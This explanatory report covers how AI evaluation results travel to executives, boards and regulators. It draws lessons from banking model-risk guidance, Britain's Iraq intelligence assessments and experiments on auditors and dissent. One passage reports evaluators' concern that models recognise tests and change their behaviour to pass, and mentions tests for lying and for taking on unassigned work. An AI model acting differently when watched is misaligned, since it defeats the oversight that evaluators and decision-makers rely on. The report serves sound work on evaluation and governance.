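# How independent AI evaluation findings reach company boards and governments

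## From test result to decision: the steps and the people

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators usually give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses. Some evaluations test for dangerous skills, such as hacking or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Others test for bad conduct, such as lying or taking on work nobody assigned. Still others examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

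Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, hold it back or fix it first. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes the routine as testing, fixing, testing again and then deciding. The people who run the tests rarely make that decision. Their findings have to reach a chief executive, a board or a government, and on the way other people shorten them, combine them with other evidence, argue over them and add recommendations. A correct result can arrive too late or in a misleading form.

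### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this work in two stages. Staff first check whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of skill at which the company's safety framework (its published policy on severe risks) requires stronger protection. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Stanford HAI's account of a university workshop, quotes the usual objection from Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

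Outside evaluators are mostly small specialist organisations, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent non-profit, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs for such groups: checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, testing the model with their own methods, and providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A company's claim of "external testing" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider checked its conclusions, since a biology firm, for example, may only have written a test for the developer to use.

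Several governments also run evaluations through institutes they set up for the purpose. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance to outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects shared methods to make results from different evaluators easier to compare. Comparison is hard at present because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, the field has no technical standards for testing the most advanced models, and assessors design their studies differently.

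### Five steps from a score to a decision

Suppose an outside evaluator gives a new model one hard task, which is to take control of a simulated company network, starting from a stolen staff password. The model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. This case is invented, but real findings go through the five steps below, whether or not anyone treats them as separate.

| Step | What someone writes or does |
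|---|---|
| Test score | 3 successes in 10 attempts. |
| Finding | With ordinary hacking tools, two hours per attempt and its safeguards switched off, the model took control of the network in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network. The evaluator had four working days. |
| Assessment | The model would probably give a criminal with little training a real chance of breaking into a small, poorly defended firm. Confidence: moderate. |
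| Policy advice | Hold the general release for three weeks while the company strengthens its safeguards. Let vetted security firms use the model in the meantime. |
| Decision | The chief executive releases the model on schedule and orders closer monitoring of user accounts. |

Even the score involves judgement. If a software crash caused two of the seven failures, the evaluator might drop those runs and report 3 of 8, or 37.5%, instead of 3 of 10. If one of the model's successes came from finding the answer in a file someone had left behind, the accurate score might be 2 of 10. Evaluators often settle such questions after seeing the results, when they know which choice will please the developer. Running the test again helps. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests sometimes discover errors in the original set-up, or find that small changes in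 prompt wording shift the result. They mostly repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

The finding adds the test conditions and the uncertainty. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% confidence interval). With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about 21% to 40%. If the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds half the time, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% would need them, but it would still score 3 or lower in about one in six ten-attempt tests. Reporting only that a model scored "below the threshold" therefore makes the result sound much more conclusive than it is, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to leave out the interval.

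The interval also accounts only for chance, not for whether the simulated network resembles a real one or whether the model behaved normally. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about settings outside it. Evaluators also worry that models recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce still counts test results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, and Mallen thinks they already give fairly strong grounds for believing that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

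An assessment draws on more than the test. The assessor also has to ask how many criminals would try this, whether the safeguards would stop them, and whether they could already do as much with an older model. Retries matter a great deal. An attacker who has a 30% chance of success per try and can try five times has an 83% chance of getting in at least once. That chance is about 30% at the low end of the interval, 7% per try, and over 99% at the high end. The same finding can therefore support a mild assessment or an alarming one, depending on whether a real firm would notice the first failed attack. The test didn't measure this because it had no defenders. The Frontier Model Forum says common reasoning errors at this step include treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence and assuming that attackers will miss simple techniques.

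Advisers weigh the consequences of each option, which requires value judgments. For example, delaying a release by three weeks may lose customers to a rival, while releasing early may expose small firms to theft. Test scores can't determine how to weigh these risks against each other. An adviser who already favours release may also soften the assessment to support it, which is one reason some bodies assign assessment and policy advice to different people.

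General standards for managing risk make a similar distinction, but in confusingly different terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual stages. In "risk analysis", an organisation determines how likely and how severe a harm is. In "risk evaluation", which in these standards does not mean testing a model, it compares the result with criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It is supposed to choose those criteria at the planning stage, before it knows the result. If the invented company raised its threshold from 50% to 70% after seeing a score of 6 in 10, this safeguard would have failed even if every later document was accurate.

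At the decision step, someone with authority chooses what to do and is responsible for that choice. The chief executive in the example, who released on schedule, may have rejected the assessment, or may have accepted it and judged the risk worth taking. Unless someone records the reason, outsiders cannot tell which, and the evaluator does not learn whether the finding was wrong, unclear or outweighed.

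### Who receives a finding, and what they can do

Inside a company, the chief executive usually has the most options. They can release the model, delay it, restrict it to certain customers, or pay for more safeguards, and they are also responsible for revenue. Some developers also appoint a senior officer responsible for the safety framework. This officer can order further tests and recommend for or against release, and in some companies must approve any release, but normally reports to the chief executive.

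A board's safety committee is a small group of directors responsible for overseeing safety. It can question managers, call for documents and hire its own advisers. It can stop a release only if the full board has given it that power, and it mostly sees what managers choose to send. The full board can also replace the chief executive. A company may also have a trust, as Anthropic does, which is a body outside ordinary management that holds certain rights over the company, such as the right to choose directors. Such rights are powerful but slow to use, so they are poorly suited to decisions about a release that is days away.

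A minister can fund a government institute, press a developer in private and propose legislation, but generally needs a law to stop a release. A regulator has the powers such a law grants, which may include demanding documents, imposing fines or ordering a product off the market. An outside evaluator has none of these powers. It can report its findings to those who do, and to the public if its agreement with the developer allows.

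### Four kinds of independence

Independence here means freedom from pressure by those who gain from a particular result. It has at least four parts, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

The reporting line determines who can promote or dismiss the evaluator. A developer's internal testers may report to a board committee instead of the head of product. This protects them from pressure from the head of product, but their salaries and shares still depend on the company's success.

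An evaluator's financial ties to a company include fees and any other business between them. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. But it works with models that the public cannot use, and companies provide some of the computing power for free when it uses their products. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these arrangements encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR is therefore largely independent financially but depends on the companies for access. Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff are to work as embedded evaluators inside Anthropic, is close to the reverse. Its evaluators will have access like that of employees, but the firm already has a separate business relationship with another part of Anthropic, aimed at getting more companies to use Anthropic's AI tools.

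Access means the model versions, documents and time that an evaluator gets. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this was because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Control of publication means the power to edit, delay or suppress the evaluator's report. Many results reach the public only through a system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model, which may give few details. SecureBio had more freedom to publish when it tested OpenAI's Astra model, but it had no power to extend the testing period. It published a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. It reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of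 testing and that SecureBio got four, after reducing the scope of its work. Under the standard's guidance, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Effective challenge

An independent evaluator can be wrong, and an assessment can misuse a sound finding, so somebody has to criticise the draft. Banking has a useful definition of effective criticism. Banks rely on mathematical models to set prices, grant loans and estimate losses, and a faulty model can lose them a lot of money. In April 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks how to control that risk in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known by its letter number, SR 11-7. Its core principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

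Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. Critics have better incentives when they are independent of the people who built the model, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence means enough technical knowledge to find the faults. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. In the invented case, a product manager might have the competence and influence to question the 3-in-10 result, but also a bonus that depends on the release date. A university statistician with no such stake could see that ten attempts are too few to support a confident claim. But if the statistician reads the report after release, it is too late to change the decision.

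The supervisors also noticed that a model's users tend to dispute results that hurt them more than results that favour them. AI companies probably have the same bias. They have more reason to look for errors in a test when a score is just above a danger threshold than when it is just below and they can publicise it. Fixing the counting rules in advance would remove some of their freedom to choose which results to question.

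The Federal Reserve and OCC say that separate reporting lines may help reviewers stay independent, but that examiners should judge independence "by actions and outcomes". A bank could show that its reviewers have influence by recording cases in which it changed a model, or its use of one, because they objected. An AI company could keep the same kind of record for its releases. The supervisors based this guidance on their own and the industry's experience, not on experiments, so it is only informed professional judgement.

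On April 17, 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but changes it. The people who challenge a model now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The new text no longer links effective challenge to pay and culture, and it drops the sentence that gave reviewers explicit authority to take their findings higher. The agencies also now cite "an urgent business need" as a reason a bank might use a model before reviewers have finished with it, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits and considers suitable controls. The 2011 text also allowed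 early use, but for cases where a lack of data or similar limits made review impossible.

The new guidance is not enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, though the agencies can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some autonomy, saying that both are new and changing fast. On November 4, the OCC addressed these systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, and creates no new requirements. It concerns how banks use AI, including AI they buy from vendors. Neither the old guidance nor the new documents require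 an AI developer to let anyone challenge its risk assessments.

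## Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee and the Iraq weapons assessments

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) is the British body that tells ministers what secret intelligence means. It dates from 1936 and sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Its members include the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the departments that use their work. They challenge draft assessments before ministers see them, and they are supposed to leave policy advice to others. The JIC has long experience of getting independent assessments to the top of a government, and its failure over Iraq's weapons has been examined unusually closely.

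In 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The government published this judgement in a dossier on September 24, and in March 2003 Britain joined the American-led invasion of Iraq. Search teams found no stockpiles. The Butler Review (*Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004) and the Iraq Inquiry (2016) later examined the committee's papers. Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the Iraq Inquiry, had been one of the Butler Review's five members, so the later inquiry is not fully independent confirmation of the earlier one.

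### From draft to minister

Before anyone assesses a secret report, the agency that collected it checks whether the source could know what he claims and whether he has a reason to lie. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) does this for its human sources. Analysts then fit together the reports that pass. The Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), the part of the Ministry of Defence that employs weapons experts, does much of this work.

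The Assessments Staff then write a draft. In 2004 they were about 30 officials on loan to the Cabinet Office from other departments. A policy department usually requests the assessment, though the JIC can also do so. Specialists from several departments debate the draft in a Current Intelligence Group, and the revised version goes to the JIC's weekly meeting. The JIC's members include the agency heads and officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Treasury and the Home Office. The committee has sometimes refused to issue a paper because the intelligence behind it was too thin. Once the members agree on an assessment, it goes to ministers and senior officials.

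In 2002 the committee issued each assessment as a single agreed text. According to the Butler Review, it published no minority reports or named dissents. If members were still uncertain after debate, they could set out two or more interpretations, but every member had to accept that each was plausible. Readers did not learn who favoured which interpretation.

The chairman presents the result and has direct access to the prime minister. But Sir John Scarlett, who held the post in 2002, told the Iraq Inquiry that a chairman has authority only because he represents the committee's views. Sir David Omand, then the government's Security and Intelligence Co-ordinator, told the inquiry that the "golden rule" is for the chairman to deliver the committee's views and "never venture a view on the policy even if asked".

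Sir Percy Cradock, chairman from 1985 to 1992, described a looser separation. He wanted intelligence and policy in "separate but adjoining rooms, with communicating doors and thin partition walls". He argued that analysts who are too far from policymakers produce work that is of no use to them, while analysts who are too close become courtiers who supply the answers policymakers want. Cradock could not have followed Omand's rule himself, because from 1984 to the end of 1993 the JIC's chairman was also the prime minister's foreign policy adviser.

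### How the caveats disappeared

Britain had no human source with reliable first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Joint Intelligence Committee acknowledged in its papers that the evidence was limited, but between March and September 2002 the central claim became firmer and the warnings weaker.

| Document | Claim about Iraq | Description of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classified assessment, March 15 | It has some biological agents and may have some chemical agents. | "sporadic and patchy" |
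| Classified assessment, September 9 | It has chemical and biological agents and weapons, and recent intelligence indicates that it is producing weapons. | "remains limited", with much of the paper based on judgement |
| Published dossier, September 24 | It has continued to produce chemical and biological agents. | Intelligence cannot reveal everything but gives "a fuller picture" |
| Prime Minister Tony Blair's foreword to the dossier | It has continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. | "established beyond doubt" |

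Four new reports from three sources persuaded the JIC to word its September assessment more firmly. The Butler Review compared the reports with the assessment and found them surprisingly weak. In one, senior Iraqi officials discussed chemical weapons, but most of them were assuming the weapons existed. Two more came from a source who passed on "common knowledge" in his circle, and the second largely repeated the first. The last came from a new informant who never reported again, and it concerned mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The JIC treated this report as confirming an earlier one, but the two were only consistent. Consistent reports can share a weakness. For example, if an agent reports that a factory has started work and a satellite photograph shows lorries outside, the agent may also have seen only the lorries.

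The September 9 assessment was also written for military planners, who needed to know how Iraq might use chemical or biological weapons if war came and had to prepare for unlikely dangers as well as likely ones. Officials writing the dossier at almost the same time shortened these precautionary judgements and included them without the caveats. This was easier because, in all three of the main 2002 assessments, the JIC put its warnings about the evidence in the body of the paper rather than in the key judgements at the front. Experienced readers of the assessments would have seen the warnings there, but the public had only the dossier.

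The JIC was also vague about likelihood. It wrote in the dossier that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon in one to two years if it obtained fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) and other essential parts from abroad. It did not estimate how likely Iraq was to get them, so readers couldn't tell whether the prospect was serious or remote.

### Who owned the dossier

Blair commissioned the dossier on September 3, when newspapers were speculating that he had already decided on war. Omand and Scarlett thought the JIC should take responsibility for it, so that it would match the intelligence. The government also wanted the committee's name on it. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications chief, told Scarlett that the document's credibility depended on its being the work of Scarlett's team. The JIC had never produced a public document before.

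Neither inquiry found that officials had made up intelligence or that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text. The Butler Review concluded that the judgements went "to (although not beyond) the outer limits of the intelligence available". It still considered publishing the text in the JIC's name a mistake, because this led readers to give the intelligence more weight than it could support.

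The foreword went further than the dossier by saying it was beyond doubt that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. In the dossier, the JIC claimed only that Iraq was producing agents, which are the poisons or germs themselves. A weapon also needs a shell or missile to carry the agent. The JIC had mentioned weapons production in its September 9 paper, but it had not established either claim beyond doubt. The prime minister's office sent the foreword to Scarlett for the committee's views. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the JIC should have objected, because a committee that puts its name to a document has a duty to protect its own integrity.

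The inquiries disagree somewhat about what the dossier was for. The Butler Review accepted that the government wanted support for a tougher general approach to Iraq, not for one particular course of action. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the government designed the dossier to "make the case" for urgent action to disarm Iraq. Both thought the government should not have combined assessment with advocacy in one document. A minister arguing for a policy organises evidence to persuade, which conflicts with an assessor's effort to word it so that readers don't rely on it too much.

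On September 11 SIS issued an important report that Iraq had speeded up its production of chemical and biological agents. To protect the source, senior managers in SIS and the DIS assessed the report themselves and did not show it to the DIS's weapons experts, who were among the people best placed to object. On September 19 Dr Brian Jones, who led a team of those experts, put his reservations about the dossier in writing, and his chemical weapons specialist did the same the next day. But their chief had agreed to the text at the JIC meeting on September 19. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the committee's other members knew of either note. SIS withdrew the report as unreliable in July 2003, after the invasion.

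### When inspectors found nothing

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in a little under four months. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, a few old and empty chemical munitions, and other signs that Iraq was breaking the rules, but no current chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme. Britain gave them leads on 19 sites. They examined nine of these at least in part and found relevant material at two: missile engines at one and nuclear documents from 1991 at the other.

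British officials mostly took the inspectors' failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. In late November SIS reported that Saddam Hussein was confident the inspectors would find nothing. Analysts concluded that he trusted his concealment and did not seriously consider that he might have no weapons. Scarlett later described the reaction in early 2003 as "well it's there", with the inspectors to blame for missing it.

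A calculation with invented numbers shows why this was a mistake. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the weapons exist, and thinks inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding them if they did. After a search that finds nothing, the analyst should be about 82% sure. If that chance were 80%, the analyst should be about 64% sure. Only an analyst who thinks inspectors could never find the weapons should remain at 90%, and nobody should become more confident. Officials who trusted their intelligence enough to send inspectors to particular sites should have lost some confidence when most of those searches failed.

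The JIC had reasons for suspicion. Iraq had lied about its weapons before, it obstructed inspectors, and it was hiding other things. An SIS officer told the Iraq Inquiry that the Iraqis "looked guilty as hell". But after an initial assessment on December 18, the JIC did not assess Iraq's official weapons declaration again, and it never formally reviewed its own judgements. On January 3, 2003, Scarlett and Blair's foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, discussed which standing judgements the committee should test again, and left Iraq's weapons off the list. The Iraq Inquiry thought a formal review should have followed the chief inspector's report of February 14 or, at the latest, his report of March 7.

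### Why collective agreement did not catch the error

Multiple reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a false assumption, the chance that at least one notices is about 97%. If they all learned the assumption from the same sources and colleagues, the chance may be little better than 50%. The JIC's procedure brought several departments together, but their representatives had mostly read the same intelligence and had believed since the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq was hiding weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the JIC nor policy officials ever identified and examined the hypothesis that Iraq might have none.

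The belief also affected how they treated new evidence. The Butler Review warns that assessors readily accept reports that fit their existing view and demand more proof for those that don't. Tim Dowse, who headed the Foreign Office's non-proliferation department, described a steady flow of minor reports about Iraqi concealment. The JIC might have found them weak if it had analysed them, but together they strengthened officials' belief that inspectors would eventually find something. The Butler Review also describes a tendency to overcorrect for earlier errors, which made it easier for a worst-case estimate to lose its caveats and become the accepted view.

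Nobody outside the committee challenged its assessments either. Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that a prime minister has to rely on the JIC's experience and integrity. The JIC did not suggest a review, and nobody asked it for one. Because it issued only agreed texts, a minister could not easily tell whether its members had argued hard before agreeing on a judgement or had never questioned it.

The JIC's closeness to policymakers probably did more to remove the caveats than to create the original mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons. The dossier was written to a political timetable, and ministers wanted to use it. Scarlett was one of Blair's close advisers, though he said he never felt he had lost control of the process and could not recall worrying deeply about the separation from policy. But the belief in hidden weapons was already more than ten years old, and American agencies shared it.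 If the JIC had stayed entirely out of the dossier, it would probably still have told ministers in private that Iraq had the weapons, but with more warnings about the evidence.

In the American estimate of October 2002, the counterpart of a JIC assessment, most US agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research recorded its dissent. The bureau considered the evidence inadequate, thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious. The search after the war supported its view that there was no active nuclear programme. However, the bureau shared the majority's mistaken judgement on chemical and biological weapons. The version of the estimate that the Central Intelligence Agency published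 that month mentioned disagreement over the tubes without naming the dissenting agencies. The recorded dissent gave readers of the classified estimate a warning that JIC readers lacked, but it did not change the majority's judgement or stop the war.

### What the government changed

The government accepted Butler's conclusions and announced its reforms in the Cabinet Office's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), which shares its main title with Butler's report. Several of them address particular failures of 2002:

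- JIC assessments now include a box describing how much secret intelligence and other information the authors had.
- If members cannot agree, the chairman notes the dissenting views on the face of the assessment.
- SIS and the DIS agreed on a way to show sensitive reports to more experts when necessary.
- The Assessments Staff must review past judgements and old evidence whenever they draft a new paper.
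- When the government uses intelligence in public, it will keep its own case separate from the JIC's assessment.

Butler also wanted a chairman who had experience of dealing with ministers and was "demonstrably beyond influence", and thus probably in his last post. A chairman who hopes for another senior job has a reason to please the people who make the appointment. Scarlett himself became head of SIS in 2004.

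The reform that came closest to providing effective challenge was a new team in the Assessments Staff to review and challenge JIC assessments. Its members do not write the drafts they criticise, but they work in the same organisation as the people who do. They were also to coordinate regular papers on unstable countries and on threats in the coming year, which would leave them less time for reviewing assessments. The Cabinet Office did not promise to record how often the team gets a draft changed, a figure that would show whether the team has influence.

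The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis (now Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment) to improve training and methods across departments. The holder does not approve individual assessments. The post was in the Cabinet Office secretariat headed by the JIC's chairman, so it too was separate from the drafters but not from the committee.

The committee still largely reviewed its own past judgements. In December 2004 the JIC compared its 2002 judgements with what search teams had found in Iraq. It admitted that Iraq had not been pursuing a nuclear weapons programme, and that it could not substantiate its claims about chemical and biological agents. But the minutes record the view that many of the judgements would have been reasonable even without the reports that SIS had withdrawn, a conclusion in which members had an obvious interest. The Iraq Inquiry later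 recommended that whenever a government publicly uses an assessment to support a policy, an independent body, such as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, should check the assessment and the underlying intelligence afterwards.

### The probability yardstick

Before the reforms, JIC drafters had no glossary. The Butler Review heard that some readers saw important differences between "we judge" and "we believe", or between intelligence that "indicates" something and intelligence that "shows" it. Drafters were in fact just using their natural language. Butler asked the intelligence community to review its conventions, and the Professional Head's office later introduced a probability yardstick, which assigns a percentage range to each of a few standard expressions. Defence Intelligence, the successor to the DIS, published these ranges in 2023:

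| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, to discourage readers from treating the boundaries as exact. An analyst who thinks an event has a 78% chance must choose between "likely" and "highly likely". Analysts report their confidence separately because two events can be equally likely on very different evidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a candidate in a country with no opinion polls might seem to have a 50% chance of winning an election, but one new report could change the second estimate a great deal.

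The yardstick would have exposed some of the vagueness of 2002. "Iraq may retain some stocks of chemical agents" could mean anything from a remote chance to a strong probability, and a drafter using the yardstick would have had to choose. But a clearer judgement can still be wrong. On March 17, 2003, Scarlett told the prime minister's office that the JIC was clear that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. If its members had used the yardstick, they might well have written "almost certain".

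## Experiments on auditors, dissent and probability words

The Butler Review and the American bank supervisors drew their recommendations from experience. Researchers have tested some of the same ideas in experiments, by changing one arrangement for some people but not others. None of the experiments below involved AI evaluation, so they apply to it only as far as the conditions are similar.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

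In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have had to file a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who cheated, but many auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the measurements cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

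Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, during 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
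- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups, so the auditors' reports could be compared with what came out of the chimneys and drains. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell just inside the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

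| Plants | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported figures low enough to pass but not so low as to look odd. The colleges found that 59% of the particle readings at these plants were over the limit, while auditors reported only 7% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. After Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that did not file, the fall was still 19 points.

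Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the reformed system.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The gap depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, because an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty only when a plant was far over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities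 in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail alone. For example, a central fund wouldn't stop a factory from looking for a lenient auditor if it could still choose its own. Paying for accuracy may have helped, because reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, although something else could have changed at the start of that year. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat visits helped too, because auditors became more accurate at plants outside the reformed system after a college had recently checked one of their readings there.

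AI developers also choose many of their evaluators. Even METR depends on developers for access, so it could lose future work if it delivered an unwelcome report. The experiment gives good reason to take that pressure seriously, but its remedy would be harder to copy in AI. In the first year, the researchers had 42 audit firms with similar licences and standard methods. Only a few groups may be able to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and random assignment does little when there are two candidates. AI evaluators also have to learn each developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors with such start-up costs. A central fund does not need a large market, but developers would have to accept evaluators they had not chosen. Gujarat's factories had a strong reason to accept theirs, because they faced closure if they refused an audit.

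Repeat checks might work better on AI test scores than on pollution readings, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a second evaluator can test the same version of a model if the developer keeps it available. But a repeat check can only verify the score. It can't show whether an evaluator was right to judge that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, or reveal that the evaluator left out a more worrying test. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore reward careful measurement, but it couldn't directly reward good judgement about rare disasters.

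### Real and assigned dissent

Organisations that worry about agreeing too easily sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view regardless of their own. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, compared this with real disagreement in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments that they believed came from other participants but that the researchers had written. In one version, everyone favoured low compensation. In the others, one person argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same either way, so any difference came from what participants believed about the dissenter. Participants then listed their thoughts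 about the case.

People who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. Real dissent did more to make people consider other views. Nemeth's team then tested whether it would help if the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. In one version the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, in another it knew that the advocate disagreed, and in the third the advocate's opinion was hidden. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in any of these versions. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth gave one explanation, that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate cannot be persuaded and has no reason to keep pressing once the exercise is over.

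Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers, whom they divided into groups of three. Real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

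Neither result shows that the group reached a better decision, because testing that requires a task with a correct answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate. Dissent can therefore help even when the dissenter is wrong, because the argument makes people share what they know.

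This supports bringing real critics into a review of an AI risk assessment before appointing a devil's advocate. Such critics may already be on staff, as Brian Jones and his chemical weapons specialist were in 2002. Their notes on the Iraq dossier were more useful than a devil's advocate on the JIC would have been.

However, the dissenters in these experiments risked nothing, since they had no manager to annoy, no shares in the company and no release to delay. The studies measured how groups respond once someone dissents, not whether employees will dissent. AI evaluation is also a small field whose specialists may have learned from the same people and may share assumptions, so finding a qualified person who sincerely disagrees may take longer than appointing a devil's advocate.

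### Structured analytic techniques

A structured analytic technique gives analysts a fixed series of steps intended to reduce bias. One popular example is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In 2002 such a table could have included a column for "Iraq has no weapons", a hypothesis that the JIC never examined. Britain's Ministry of Defence included ACH in a handbook for its analysts in 2013, even though researchers had hardly tested it.

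Tests since then have been discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, trained some intelligence analysts in ACH and asked them to use it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. Other analysts from the same cohort received no training and could use any method. The information given to the analysts was enough to calculate the correct probabilities. The ACH group was slightly less accurate than the untrained group, and its probabilities were less coherent. For example, its probabilities for all the possible answers were less likely to add up to 100%.

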